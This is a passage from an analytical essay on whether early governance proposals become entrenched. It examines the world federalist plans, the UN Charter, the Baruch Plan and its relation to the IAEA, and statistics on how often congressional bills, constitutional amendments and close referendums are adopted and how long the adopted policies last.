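A braver campaign might well have kept more members, but it seems much less likely that it could have led to a world government. The Soviet Union had never supported the idea, and Moscow radio called Meyer the "fig leaf of American imperialism". The Soviet Union also had reasons to oppose it. The United States could count on far more votes in the General Assembly than the communist countries could, so a UN without a veto might have authorised a war against the Soviet Union.

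The federalists had also predicted that the world would have to "federate or disintegrate" within a few years. *The Development of United World Federalist Thought and Policy* (1955) noted that it had done neither. This was a serious problem for the movement, because its main argument was that there was no alternative to federation.

The case only partly supports Leicht's argument. Public concern after Hiroshima made radical proposals respectable, as he would predict, and got them as far as hearings in Congress. But concern alone did not get them adopted, and within five years the same fear of war was working against them.

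### Connecticut's forgotten resolution

Connecticut was one of six states that applied in 1949 for a constitutional convention. Its legislature wanted an amendment that would let the United States negotiate with other countries over a constitution for a world federal government. Congress must call a convention if two-thirds of the states apply, and the world federalists never came close to that threshold, which was 32 states at the time and is 34 today. The United States has never held such a convention on any subject, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *Resolution Rescinding Previous Applications of the General Assembly* (2025).

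The application stayed in force for about 76 years. On 28 April 2025 (Open States, *HJ 49*, 2025), Connecticut's House of Representatives voted to rescind it, along with a 1958 application about taxes on non-residents. The vote was 145–0, with six members not voting (Hartford Business Journal, *State House unanimously agrees*). The state Senate agreed on 8 May. Tom O'Dea, a Republican member, told the House that he carried a copy of the Constitution and was embarrassed not to have known about the application.

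The rule was formally in force for 76 years, but it was not entrenched. It constrained nobody and changed no official's decisions, and no business or agency had built anything around it. It was also very easy to remove, as not one legislator voted to keep it once they considered it. An entrenched rule survives although many people want to change it, whereas this application survived because hardly anyone knew it existed.

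Opponents of Maryland's 1949 resolution still cared enough about it in 1951 to repeal it. Connecticut's stayed on the books far longer because it mattered less. Measuring the success of early proposals by how long they last would therefore wrongly rank Connecticut's resolution above Maryland's.

### The plan that governments adopted

Planning for what became the UN Charter also began well before the war ended. Leo Pasvolsky, an economist who advised Secretary of State Cordell Hull, pressed for work on the postwar order soon after the war in Europe began. In early 1941, while the United States was still neutral, he took charge of a new State Department division for this research. After Pearl Harbor, a larger advisory committee brought in outside experts and members of Congress.

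The planners considered bold ideas at first, and Baratta thinks their discussions in 1942 and 1943 were one of the two moments when the United States came closest to supporting a world federation. The other was the negotiation over the Baruch Plan in 1946. But the State Department's text proposed an organisation of sovereign states. The staff had a draft charter by August 1943, and President Roosevelt approved an outline in February 1944. That spring Hull began showing the plans to senators from both parties. He remembered that the Senate had kept the United States out of the League of Nations after the First World War.

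At Dumbarton Oaks, from August to October 1944, American officials negotiated over their draft with the British and the Soviets, and then with the British and the Chinese. They could not agree on how the Security Council should vote, so Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled that at Yalta in February 1945, giving each permanent member a veto over any action to enforce peace. When smaller countries attacked the veto at the San Francisco conference that spring, Tom Connally, a senator in the American delegation, told them they could go home and report that they had torn up the Charter, and he ripped up his own copy. The conference kept the veto. Fifty countries signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, and the US Senate approved it on 28 July by 89 votes to 2.

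The UN Charter is a clear case of an early proposal that became entrenched. The delegates finished it six weeks before Hiroshima, and hardly any of them knew that an atomic bomb was possible. The five permanent members still have their vetoes. Many governments have wanted to change this for decades, but any amendment needs the consent of all five.

Part of the Charter was never carried out. Member states were to put troops at the Security Council's disposal under "special agreements" with the Council. The Congressional Record (1945) shows that on the day of the vote, senators received a statement from President Truman about the approval of these agreements, but no country has ever concluded one.

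### Authorship, ambition and consent

The federalist plans and the Charter differed in who wrote them, how much power they would have transferred and what they offered the great powers. The last difference is clearest in the American share of the votes.

| Plan | Written by | What countries would give up | America's voice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Union Now* (1939) | A journalist | Control of defence, currency, trade, citizenship and communications | 126 seats in one house, 8 in the other | Not adopted |
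| UN Charter (1945) | State Department staff, then the negotiating governments | Little for the great powers; other members must obey Security Council decisions | A veto | In force since October 1945 |
| Chicago draft (1948) | A committee of academics | Armed forces, and wide powers over money, trade and migration | About 9 of 99 council seats | Not adopted |
| Clark and Sohn (1958) | A lawyer and a law professor | All military forces | 30 of 625 votes | Not adopted |

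Clark and Sohn's plan would have given the United States less than 5% of the votes in the body responsible for peace and security. The Charter let the United States and the Soviet Union each block any enforcement action alone. Senators who worried about sovereignty could therefore vote for the Charter without much risk, which helps to explain why only two voted against it.

Pasvolsky's staff also worked for one of the governments that would have to adopt the plan. They learned early what senators and allies would refuse and could change the draft before anyone had to take a public position. The Chicago committee could publish whatever it liked, but no government had asked for its draft or helped write it.

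The Charter differed from its rivals in all these ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. Other cases from the period help a little. On 16 June 1940, with France collapsing, Churchill's government offered France a complete union with Britain. The proposal was official, extremely urgent and at least as ambitious as Streit's, but the French cabinet turned it down the same day. The Baruch Plan was official American policy and failed without Soviet agreement. Official authorship was not enough when a proposal asked for a great deal and a country whose consent it needed refused.

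Timing also worked against the federalists. Streit's book came out before the official planning began, but the Chicago committee started work in November 1945, a month after the Charter entered into force. From then on, the obvious route to a world government was to amend the Charter, which any of the five permanent members could block. Some federalists wanted to bypass this rule. The American framers had done something similar in 1787, when they let their Constitution take effect after nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, although the existing rules required all thirteen.

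An early version of Clark and Sohn's plan, from 1953, would have taken effect once four-fifths of all countries, with five-sixths of the world's population, had ratified it. China had more than a sixth of the world's people, so it could have blocked the plan by itself.

Governments therefore ignored the other early proposals partly because one had become entrenched. Once the Charter existed, a rival plan had to be so much better that five suspicious governments would give up what they had just secured.

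### Did the federalists have indirect effects?

Some people object that the federalists failed only in a narrow sense, because their ideas shaped later institutions. If so, at least some of the plans partly survived.

The claim is plausible for Clark and Sohn. Baratta says their book contributed substantially to the movement for general disarmament. In September 1961, American and Soviet negotiators agreed on principles for complete disarmament in stages, with international inspectors and a UN peace force. This McCloy–Zorin agreement resembles the book in several respects. However, Nikita Khrushchev had already proposed general disarmament to the UN for his own reasons. Neither side carried out the agreement, so even if the book influenced its text, that influence did not lead to disarmament.

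Kennedy's career is a similar case. In June 1963, fourteen years after he sponsored the House resolution, he called in a speech at American University for "a new effort to achieve world law". Wofford and Daley see this as a return to the same idea. The speech also announced talks on a nuclear test ban, and a limited ban followed within months. But the ban was an ordinary treaty between governments, the kind of agreement the federalists considered inadequate.

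European integration is the most important example. According to Baratta, Churchill's offer of union in 1940 inspired Jean Monnet, who guided the creation of the European Community, and British federalists impressed Altiero Spinelli, an Italian campaigner for a united Europe. In 1984 Spinelli led the group that wrote a draft treaty on European union, which the European Parliament approved by 237 votes to 31. Governments never ratified it, though Baratta argues that it led towards the Single European Act of 1986 and the Maastricht Treaty of 1992.

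These links are more to the wider federalist tradition than to the American blueprints. Monnet's first success was a shared authority for coal and steel in six countries, which had little in common with a world parliament except the principle that states could pool some of their sovereignty. The French government also backed him, and its foreign minister announced the plan as official policy in 1950.

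Baratta found that world federalists had little influence on the limits to national sovereignty that France, Italy and West Germany accepted in their postwar constitutions for the sake of peace. Hardly any of the drafters were world federalists, and most would have been surprised or offended by the label. The one exception he found was Joe Heydecker, the president of a federalist group in Munich, who apparently influenced Article 24 of the German constitution. Baratta is openly sympathetic to the movement and had every reason to look for more influence, so his finding is strong evidence against a large effect.

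The evidence that these plans influenced human rights law is also weak. Baratta describes human rights treaties and the International Criminal Court as steps towards world law, because they apply to individuals as well as states, but they did not necessarily result from the plans. The Charter had already called for a commission on human rights in 1945, and that commission was working on the Universal Declaration a year before the Chicago draft appeared. The criminal court's clearest precedents are the trials of German and Japanese leaders after the war, which the victorious governments set up.

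A better candidate is the law of the sea. The Chicago draft declared that earth, water, air and energy were the common property of the human race. Elisabeth Mann Borgese, who was married to the committee's secretary, later organised conferences on the law of the sea and worked with Arvid Pardo, the Maltese ambassador to the UN. In 1967 Pardo proposed a similar principle, that the deep seabed should be the "common heritage of mankind", and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea adopted it in 1982. Pardo usually gets the credit, and the idea had other sources, but Borgese helped to promote it.

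## The Baruch Plan and the survival of parts of a rejected proposal

If Borgese did carry the idea of common property from the Chicago draft into the law of the sea, one part of a failed plan outlived the rest by decades. On a third view of early proposals, such partial survival is the usual result, because later negotiators face the same problem and reuse what they can. Looking only at whether a document became law would overlook the parts that survived in later agreements.

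The view that parts of a rejected proposal survive in later agreements is easy to confirm and hard to refute, because any two plans for controlling the same technology will share some features. Their drafters face the same technical facts. If a draft from 1946 and a treaty from 1956 both provide for inspectors, the reason may only be that both groups wanted to catch cheating. Borrowing is easier to believe when the later text copies or cites the earlier one, or when both contain an odd detail that two groups are unlikely to invent separately.

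The American plan for international control of atomic energy, which Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946, is a good test of whether early proposals last. It never became a treaty, but an international atomic agency has existed since 1957, and historians can compare the drafts written between the two.

### Seven proposals in two years

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes seven influential proposals from the period. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr wrote the first in a memorandum for President Roosevelt in July 1944, a year before the first atomic test. He warned of an arms race and wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. He called for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security", but did not explain how anyone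 would check compliance. When Bohr met Roosevelt, he mainly made the president wonder whether he was a security risk, though Bohr left thinking that he had made an impression. Churchill thought Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

That September, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and James Conant, the president of Harvard, sent a memorandum to the Secretary of War. Like Bohr, they feared an arms race and wanted scientific information to flow freely, though they would have kept manufacturing and military details secret. They added a proposal for inspections by an international organisation. The overlap with Bohr may only reflect what many scientists on the project already believed.

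Bush wrote a more detailed plan for Secretary of State James Byrnes in November 1945, three months after Hiroshima. He kept the information exchange and inspections, and arranged them in stages. A UN agency would first spread basic science. Inspectors would then start work while countries gradually shared what they knew about raw materials and factories. The United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end.

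In December a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky, who had led the planning for the UN Charter, turned Bush's plan into the department's official one. They kept his stages but allowed a later stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Byrnes took the plan to a conference in Moscow, where the Soviet government agreed to set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that the General Assembly created the Commission in January 1946 with a resolution that reproduced the Moscow text unchanged. The resolution said that completing each stage successfully should build confidence before the next one began, so the committee's provision for overlapping stages was already gone.

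Byrnes also appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to work out an American position. The committee asked five consultants for advice. David Lilienthal, the head of a large public power company, chaired the group, but the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer taught the others about atomic energy and did much of the drafting. The consultants finished within ten weeks of the committee's creation. Their report, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* by Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

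The consultants kept the stages and the sharing of information. Bush and Conant sat on Acheson's committee, which explains how their ideas reached the report. Both of Bush's earlier plans had relied on inspection, but the consultants rejected it as the main safeguard.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The consultants thought that inspectors could not enforce a ban on weapons if each country was free to develop atomic energy. Making fuel for a power station and material for a bomb involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would often have to guess what a factory's owners intended. The job would take many highly trained people, and good scientists would not want to spend their careers as police. Countries that suspected each other would also have a strong motive to start secret programmes.

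The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN that would own and run everything dangerous, including uranium mines and the plants that made fissile material (material that can sustain an atomic explosion). A country that ran its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever its reasons, so nobody would have to judge its intent, and other countries would find out long before it had a bomb. Countries could still run research reactors and power stations under licence.

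The Authority would also do research, to attract good scientists and to recognise new dangers early. It would spread its plants around the world in a "strategic balance", so that if the system collapsed and every government seized the plants on its own territory, none would have a large lead.

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, and he changed it. In his speech of 14 June, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority, its control of dangerous plants, its research and its licences. After mining executives objected to international ownership of mines, he asked only for "dominion" over uranium and thorium, which could mean different things in different places. He added "immediate, swift, and sure punishment"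 for violators.

The order of the stages caused the first serious dispute. The Authority would first survey the world's uranium and thorium, while the United States would give up its bombs only once the whole system worked. Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, compared this to a card game. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and would have to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. The Soviet newspaper *Pravda* asked why the Americans could keep making bombs in the meantime.

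Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed Baruch's order when he presented his government's plan on 19 June. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and UN committees would work out how to share information and check compliance. Gromyko kept almost nothing from Baruch's plan except the general aims the UN had already set. He had little reason to expect agreement, because the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could verify that other countries were not building bombs.

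The other dispute was about the Security Council veto, which let a permanent member block punishment of any country, including itself. Baruch insisted that no veto should protect violators of the atomic treaty. Gromyko rejected any weakening of the rule that the great powers had to agree. The veto had already made a world government harder to establish, and it now hindered a much narrower plan as well.

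Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch was wrong to fight over the veto. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by going to war, and a Security Council vote would hardly matter. But Baruch had told the American public that the veto issue was crucial, which left him little room to compromise.

### The vote and the reasons for failure

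At the end of December 1946 the Commission voted on a report that drew mainly on the American proposals. Ten of its twelve members voted in favour, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The abstentions were enough to stop the plan because, as the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains, it next had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council sent the matter back in March 1947.

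The Commission produced two more reports and admitted in May 1948 that it was deadlocked. That autumn the General Assembly approved the majority's plan in a nonbinding vote of 40 to 6, with 4 abstentions. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test. Large majorities had supported the plan at every step, but it could not work without the Soviet Union.

Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail. After August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to building a Soviet bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Many American officials did not much want a deal either. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, usually told them that the Soviet Union would need about twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed less than four. Inspections were also a problem that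 better drafting could not easily have solved, because any thorough enough to reassure Washington would have shown the United States where to bomb the Soviet programme.

In their view, a clearer and better-informed policy process would probably not have saved the plan. That would have taken a very different world, perhaps one in which Stalin had died in 1945 or both sides already had similar arsenals. Oppenheimer put more of the blame on American diplomacy. Summerscales (2026) reports in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Oppenheimer called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement" and thought the United States should have approached Soviet leaders directly. Given Stalin's commitment to the bomb, a direct approach seems unlikely to have been enough.

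Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the result. They advise readers to learn more from how people formed beliefs and made decisions than from the outcome. If the failure had so many causes, the case provides very little evidence about whether a better or later draft would have succeeded.

### Success in Washington

Within the American government, the same proposal was far more successful than most expert reports. The consultants dated their report 16 March 1946, and Baruch presented a modified version as official policy less than three months later.

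The plan had an unusually good start. Byrnes had commissioned the work, partly to keep atomic diplomacy in the State Department and out of the hands of Congress, so the plan had institutional support before it was written. It also had support from different groups, as Acheson brought in much of the State Department and Oppenheimer brought in the atomic scientists. Byrnes's diplomacy in late 1945 had run into trouble because he left out powerful members of Congress.

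Once the plan was official, it became hard to change. The consultants had described their work "not as a final plan, but as a place to begin", and Baruch offered his own version as a basis for discussion. But as Wu notes, people eventually treated it as a rather firm American position. By mid-1947 even Oppenheimer wanted the United States to withdraw from the talks. Some other officials who had helped make the plan agreed with him, but American allies objected and the talks went on for two more years.

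The plan meets most of the definition of entrenchment, though only inside one government and for about three years. It was official policy, it still shaped decisions after its main author had lost faith in it, and dropping it would have upset allies. It never became international law, so a researcher would record it as a failure when counting treaties but as an unusually quick success when counting official policies.

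### A mistake that survived its correction

The consultants' line between safe and dangerous activities relied partly on an idea called denaturing. Uranium and plutonium each have several isotopes, which are forms of an element with different weights. The consultants thought the Authority could add an isotope to reactor fuel that would make the fuel useless in a bomb but still able to produce power. Ordinary chemistry cannot separate isotopes, so a country would need a large and conspicuous plant to undo the mixing. If this worked, governments could safely run their own power stations.

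The report admitted that denaturing was not foolproof, but readers overestimated the protection it offered. Less than two weeks after the State Department published the report, Groves called together twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer and one of his fellow consultants, to clear up the confusion. Their statement, in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), explained that denaturing alone could not provide adequate safety. A country could probably build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs in one to three years, and it might need only months if it already had a plant. The scientists still expected denaturing to help as part of a larger system.

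In June Baruch told the UN that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing, but under his plan the Authority would still supply denatured material to national programmes. The UN Commission's first two reports also allowed for its use if it proved feasible. Wu found that 25 years later nobody had demonstrated denaturing in practice, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that it was not technically possible.

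Uranium can be denatured to a limited extent. Most nuclear power stations now use fuel that contains too little uranium-235 for a bomb, but a country with an enrichment plant can raise the concentration. Plutonium has no equally good denaturant.

Experts corrected the idea almost at once, but the drafters kept the provision and added warnings. Removing it would have meant deciding again which reactors countries could run themselves, and the whole proposal depended on that division.

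The consultants also thought uranium was scarce enough for one agency to control. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on Baruch's team, doubted it, and by the 1950s geologists had found so much uranium that it was no longer practical for one agency to own all the mines. Secrecy made such assumptions harder to check. For example, the report proposed keeping thorium out of certain reactors, but the consultants could not explain why because it was still secret that a reactor could turn thorium into fissile material.

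If governments had signed the treaty in 1947, they would have built the world's atomic industry around these two mistakes. The plan provided for constant review of which activities were safe and which were dangerous. But a government that already had a reactor full of plutonium classified as safe would have had good reason to object when the Authority tried to take it away.

### From the Authority to the Vienna agency

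President Eisenhower returned to the idea of an international atomic agency on 8 December 1953, in a speech to the UN that launched the Atoms for Peace programme. He proposed that countries give some of their uranium and fissile material to an agency that would make it available for peaceful uses. The State Department's internal *History of IAEA Negotiations* calls this speech the "genesis" of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). American diplomats then negotiated with the Soviet Union and later with other governments. An international conference adopted the agency's Statute in October 1956, and it took effect in July 1957. The Statute is still the agency's legal foundation, so governments eventually entrenched a plan for international oversight of atomic energy.

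The link between Atoms for Peace in 1953 and the IAEA is therefore well documented, but the link between the Baruch Plan of 1946 and Atoms for Peace is much less certain. Summerscales calls Atoms for Peace "a modified successor to the Baruch Plan" and the IAEA a weaker version of the Authority, but cites no draft or memoir in which Eisenhower's advisers say they used the earlier plan. They must have known about it, because it had been American policy for years. It is plausible that they borrowed from it, but we don't know which parts they took, if any.

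| Part of the 1946 plan | Later counterpart | Evidence of borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| One agency both promotes and polices atomic energy | The IAEA does both | An unusual shared feature, but no document |
| An international body owns fissile material | Euratom, in Western Europe; the IAEA may hold material that countries give it | Resemblance only |
| Inspectors check national plants | IAEA inspections, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires | Weak, as the idea is older than the plan and the consultants gave it a minor role |
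| An international body controls uranium mines | None | – |
| No veto on punishment | None; the IAEA reports violators to the Security Council | – |
| The United States gives up its bombs | Only a promise to negotiate, in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | – |

The best evidence that the IAEA descends from the Baruch Plan is that both combine promoting atomic energy with policing it. Baruch wanted the Authority to foster beneficial uses as well as prevent misuse. In *Atoms for Peace*, Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) listed this combination first among several ways they thought the IAEA would be unique among international organisations. Bechhoefer had worked on the early American arms control negotiations at the State Department, so at least one expert on the IAEA knew the Baruch Plan well. But because atomic energy has both civilian and military uses, the IAEA's drafters could have arrived at the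 same design independently.

Inspection is a poor example of a part that survived, though it is the one people cite most often. IAEA inspectors visit plants that countries own and run themselves, an arrangement that Oppenheimer's group of consultants rejected because they expected national rivalry to destroy it. Bush and Conant had proposed international inspections in 1944, and Baruch gave inspections more weight than the consultants had. If later negotiators borrowed inspection from anyone, they took it from the parts of the American proposals that the consultants liked least.

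Euratom, the atomic community that six Western European countries founded in 1957, came closer to the consultants' main idea. Its treaty made the community the formal owner of fissile material in the member states, apart from material for defence, but members could still run their own reactors. Its founders also had a simpler model in the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which had put fissile material in the United States under government ownership. Euratom's ownership of fissile material is therefore weak evidence that it borrowed from the plan.

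The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 may owe as much to a Soviet proposal as to the Baruch Plan. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspections, but keep their own atomic industries. In June 1947 the Soviet Union put forward a more detailed proposal than Gromyko's first one. Shils's *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* reported that the majority on the UN Commission rejected it as inadequate. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation at the time, later wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that the proposal "bears a great similarity to the NPT". This resemblance, too, does not prove that anyone copied it, but it shows how easily a historian who begins with the Baruch Plan could credit the plan with features that its opponents also proposed.

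Even when parts of a plan survive, the result may be worse than the original. The consultants wanted to spread the benefits of atomic energy because an international body would own the dangerous plants. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States spread the benefits but let individual countries own the plants. India later made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. But inspections of national plants have lasted for more than sixty years and only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the consultants were probably too pessimistic in calling this system unworkable.

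### What each view can claim

The UN never adopted the Baruch Plan, but the plan still set American policy until 1949, so by the definition used so far it was not ignored. Williams (2005), in *The Quick and the Dead*, wrote that it "faded into oblivion" within months, which is a fair description of its chances of becoming a treaty. The best support for the view that early proposals are ignored is that the talks did nothing to slow the arms race. There were fewer than 20 nuclear warheads in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

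The case gives some support to worries about entrenchment. A handful of advisers wrote the basic text in a few weeks, with at least two serious technical errors, and their government was soon committed to most of it. The errors did no lasting damage because the treaty failed. However, the first draft did not bind later officials. Baruch changed the treatment of mines, punishment and the veto within three months, and Eisenhower's government dropped international ownership of mines and plants.

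The evidence that parts of a rejected proposal survive is strongest over short periods. From 1944 to 1946 the American drafts passed between people who knew each other, and Baruch offered the other delegations copies of the consultants' report, so it is easy to show what each author kept. After 1953 the evidence is mostly resemblance to the earlier proposals, and the features that disappeared were the ones that would have taken the most power from governments. This is a reason for caution when citing the IAEA as a model for governing AI, because governments never accepted the stronger agency that the experts had designed.

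Historians look for traces of the Baruch Plan partly because an international atomic agency was later created, so the case cannot show how often parts of rejected plans survive.

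## How often proposals are adopted and how long adopted ones last

To replace the invented rates in the earlier table with real ones, we need records that include failed proposals as well as adopted ones. The best such records are American, because clerks in Congress and the states record every bill and referendum. Few of these proposals addressed a situation that had not yet arisen, so the rates are only a rough guide to the prospects of something like a draft treaty on AI.

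### Bills in Congress

Members of the US Congress introduced 108,086 bills between 1999 and 2016, and 3,728 of them, or about 3.5%, became law. Amelia Strauss and Daniel Schuman published these figures in an analysis of the House of Representatives for First Branch Forecast, a newsletter about Congress, but the total almost certainly includes Senate bills. Brookings' *House Workload, 80th-113th Congresses, 1947-2014* (2017) lists between 6,030 and 6,845 House bills and joint resolutions for each of the last three Congresses it covers, and nine Congresses at that pace would produce only about 60,000.

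Bills with many sponsors become law much more often. Strauss and Schuman found 450 House measures from the same years with at least 218 sponsors, a majority of the chamber. Of these, 102 (22.7%) became law, more than six times the general rate. Sponsorship probably did not cause all of the difference, since members also like to join bills that are likely to pass anyway.

Even measures sponsored by a majority of House members usually did not change policy. Strauss and Schuman classed 307 of the 450 measures as substantive, and only 86 of those (28%) became law or reached the Senate. Another 198 never moved beyond introduction. The 143 non-substantive measures mostly concerned matters such as gold medals, commemorative coins and the names of buildings, and 90 of them (63%) became law or reached the Senate. The world federalists' resolution of 1949 had at most 111 sponsors in the House, about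 half of a majority.

The adoption rate depends on what counts as a bill, and it changes over time. POPVOX (2011) put it at about 5% for the years since 1999, excluding resolutions, which generally do not become law. DeSilver (2026), in *So Far, the 119th Congress Is Among the Least Productive*, counted 121 laws from the current Congress by mid-October 2026, compared with 106 from the previous one at the same point. The previous Congress finished with 274, according to Legis1, because it passed most of its laws in the final months. If the current Congress passes as many more by the end of its term, it will finish with about 290. TribLive reported earlier in the year that members were on pace to introduce more than 23,000 bills and resolutions, which would mean an adoption rate of about 1.3%. The actual rate may be a little higher, because members introduce more bills early in a term, so the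 final total will probably be lower than TribLive's projection.

These figures also miss bills that pass inside other bills. Congress often combines many proposals in one large law, and the original bills remain on record as failures. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) looked for such "hitchhiker" bills and found that more Senate bills became law inside House laws than on their own, so counting them would more than double the number of successful Senate bills. In *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made*, the same three researchers add that they had not yet looked for bills that passed only in part or in a later Congress. Such bills are the closest equivalent in ordinary legislation to the partial survival that people claim for the Baruch Plan. The share of bills that had some effect on the law is therefore higher than 3.5%.

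### Counting proposals instead of bills

One proposal can also appear in many bills. *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals* (Burstein, Froese and Bauldry, 2005) defines a proposal as a set of identical or nearly identical bills, introduced in one or more Congresses. If ten members introduce the same text and Congress passes one copy, the success rate is 10% when counting bills and 100% when counting proposals.

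Burstein and his co-authors drew a stratified random sample of 60 proposals from the Congress of 1989–1990 and measured how many sponsors each attracted over time. They found that proposals generally stayed on the agenda only briefly. The share of the 60 that became law could differ greatly from the share among all proposals, because a stratified sample takes a chosen number of cases from each of several groups. Estimating the overall adoption rate would require weighting each group by its true size.

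The sample is more useful for showing what happens to a typical proposal. Burstein concludes in a later book, *American Public Opinion, Advocacy, and Policy in Congress*, that there is so little political activity on most issues that organised interests hardly matter. He suggests that politics may be less a battle between those interests and the public than a struggle for attention. This supports the view that most early proposals are ignored, and it applies to bills that already have a sponsor in Congress.

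Little happened on most of the 98 federal issues that Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) followed for about four years in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, even though professional lobbyists were working on them and each issue had an average of 23 important participants. They found the issues by asking a random sample of Washington lobbyists to name the last federal issue they had worked on, whether or not the government had taken it up, and they interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials. This method favoured issues that many organisations were working on, so an idea without any lobbyists would presumably do worse.

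Baumgartner and his colleagues also found that one of the best predictors of a group's success was whether it was defending existing policy, which is consistent with the earlier point about inertia.

### Amendments to the US Constitution

A constitutional amendment is closer in ambition to a plan for a new political order than an ordinary bill is, and much harder to adopt. Two-thirds of each chamber of Congress must approve it, and three-quarters of the states must then ratify it. Members of Congress had proposed about 11,985 amendments by January 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Measures Proposed to Amend the Constitution*). Congress sent only 33 of them to the states, which ratified 27 (Leubsdorf 2024, *Proposals to Amend the U.S. Constitution*).

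| Group of proposals | Number | Adopted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bills in Congress, 1999–2016 | 108,086 | 3,728 | About 3.5% |
| House measures with at least 218 sponsors, 1999–2016 | 450 | 102 | 22.7% |
| Constitutional amendments proposed in Congress, 1789–2025 | About 11,985 | 27 | 0.23% |
| Constitutional amendments that Congress sent to the states | 33 | 27 | 82% |

About one in 444 proposed constitutional amendments was ratified. Nearly all the others failed in Congress, and the states ratified more than four in five of those that Congress approved. The success rate has also fallen. Members of Congress have introduced more than 1,400 amendments since 1992, according to the National Constitution Center's *Newly proposed constitutional amendments face steep challenges*, and Congress has not sent any of them to the states.

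Some proposals counted as failures are adopted later. Congress approved what is now the Twenty-Seventh Amendment, on the pay of its members, in September 1789, but the states did not finish ratifying it until May 1992.

An amendment that Congress approved in 1861 shows the danger of entrenchment. It would have protected slavery in the states from any later amendment giving Congress the power to abolish it. The House passed it by 133 votes to 65, and two days later the Senate passed it by 24 to 12, exactly the two-thirds required. Seven southern states had already left the Union, and many members hoped to prevent a war. The war began the next month, too few states ratified the amendment, and in 1865 the states ratified one that abolished slavery. In a table of adoption rates, the 1861 amendment is one of six that the states did not ratify, but it would have done far more harm than the average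 failed amendment if ratified.

A proposal can also fail while its supporters get most of what they wanted by other means. In 1924, after the Supreme Court had struck down ordinary laws on child labour, Congress approved a constitutional amendment on the subject, but too few states ratified it. In 1938 Congress passed a new law restricting child labour, and the Court upheld it in 1941.

### A century of close referendums

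We need to know both how often proposals are adopted and how long adopted policies last. Old laws are a misleading guide to the second because the popular ones would probably exist today even if they had lost the original vote. Finding that most laws from 1920 are still in force therefore doesn't show that passing them then made much difference.

The economist Zach Freitas-Groff tried to separate the two in a 2023 paper written at Stanford. He traced more than 800 state policies that voters had decided in close referendums since 1900, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy*. He used a method called regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above a threshold with those just below it. A proposal that won 50.5% of the vote was probably about as popular as one that won 49.5%, but only the first became law. If the two groups differ decades later, the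 most likely reason is the referendum result.

In symbols, let V be a proposal's share of the vote and c the share it needs, usually 50%. Let Y(t) be 1 if the policy is in force t years after the vote, and 0 if it is not. The effect of passing is then

effect(t) = E[Y(t) | V just above c] − E[Y(t) | V just below c]

where E means the average over many proposals. The method assumes that nothing else relevant changes abruptly at the threshold. This would be false if, for example, one side could reliably arrange to win by a handful of votes.

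Freitas-Groff compared policies that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, using votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold. After 100 years, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed, which were in force because they had passed later. Narrowly passing a policy therefore raised the chance that it was in force a century later by about 40 percentage points. The 100-year figures rest on fewer cases than the 20-year and 40-year figures because they only include votes from before the mid-1920s, but the effect was also above 40 points after 20 and 40 years.

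The right figure for persistence in the formula is 80%, the share of adopted policies that remain. The 40 points are a better measure of how much difference adoption made. About half of the narrow winners still in force after a century would probably have been in force anyway, because somebody would have passed them later.

Many of the proposals that narrowly lost were adopted within a few years or decades of their defeat. After that, the gap between narrow winners and narrow losers closed very slowly. Charities that estimate the value of political campaigns had often assumed that a victory brings a policy forward by only about five years. Freitas-Groff's results suggest the true figure is more than ten times that.

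To test whether old policies survive because they are trivial and nobody bothers to repeal them, Freitas-Groff rated each policy's importance and looked at official forecasts of its impact on public finances. Neither predicted how long the effect lasted. The effect was larger when he excluded policies that had arguably become obsolete, because legislators often repeal obsolete laws.

### Why policies persist

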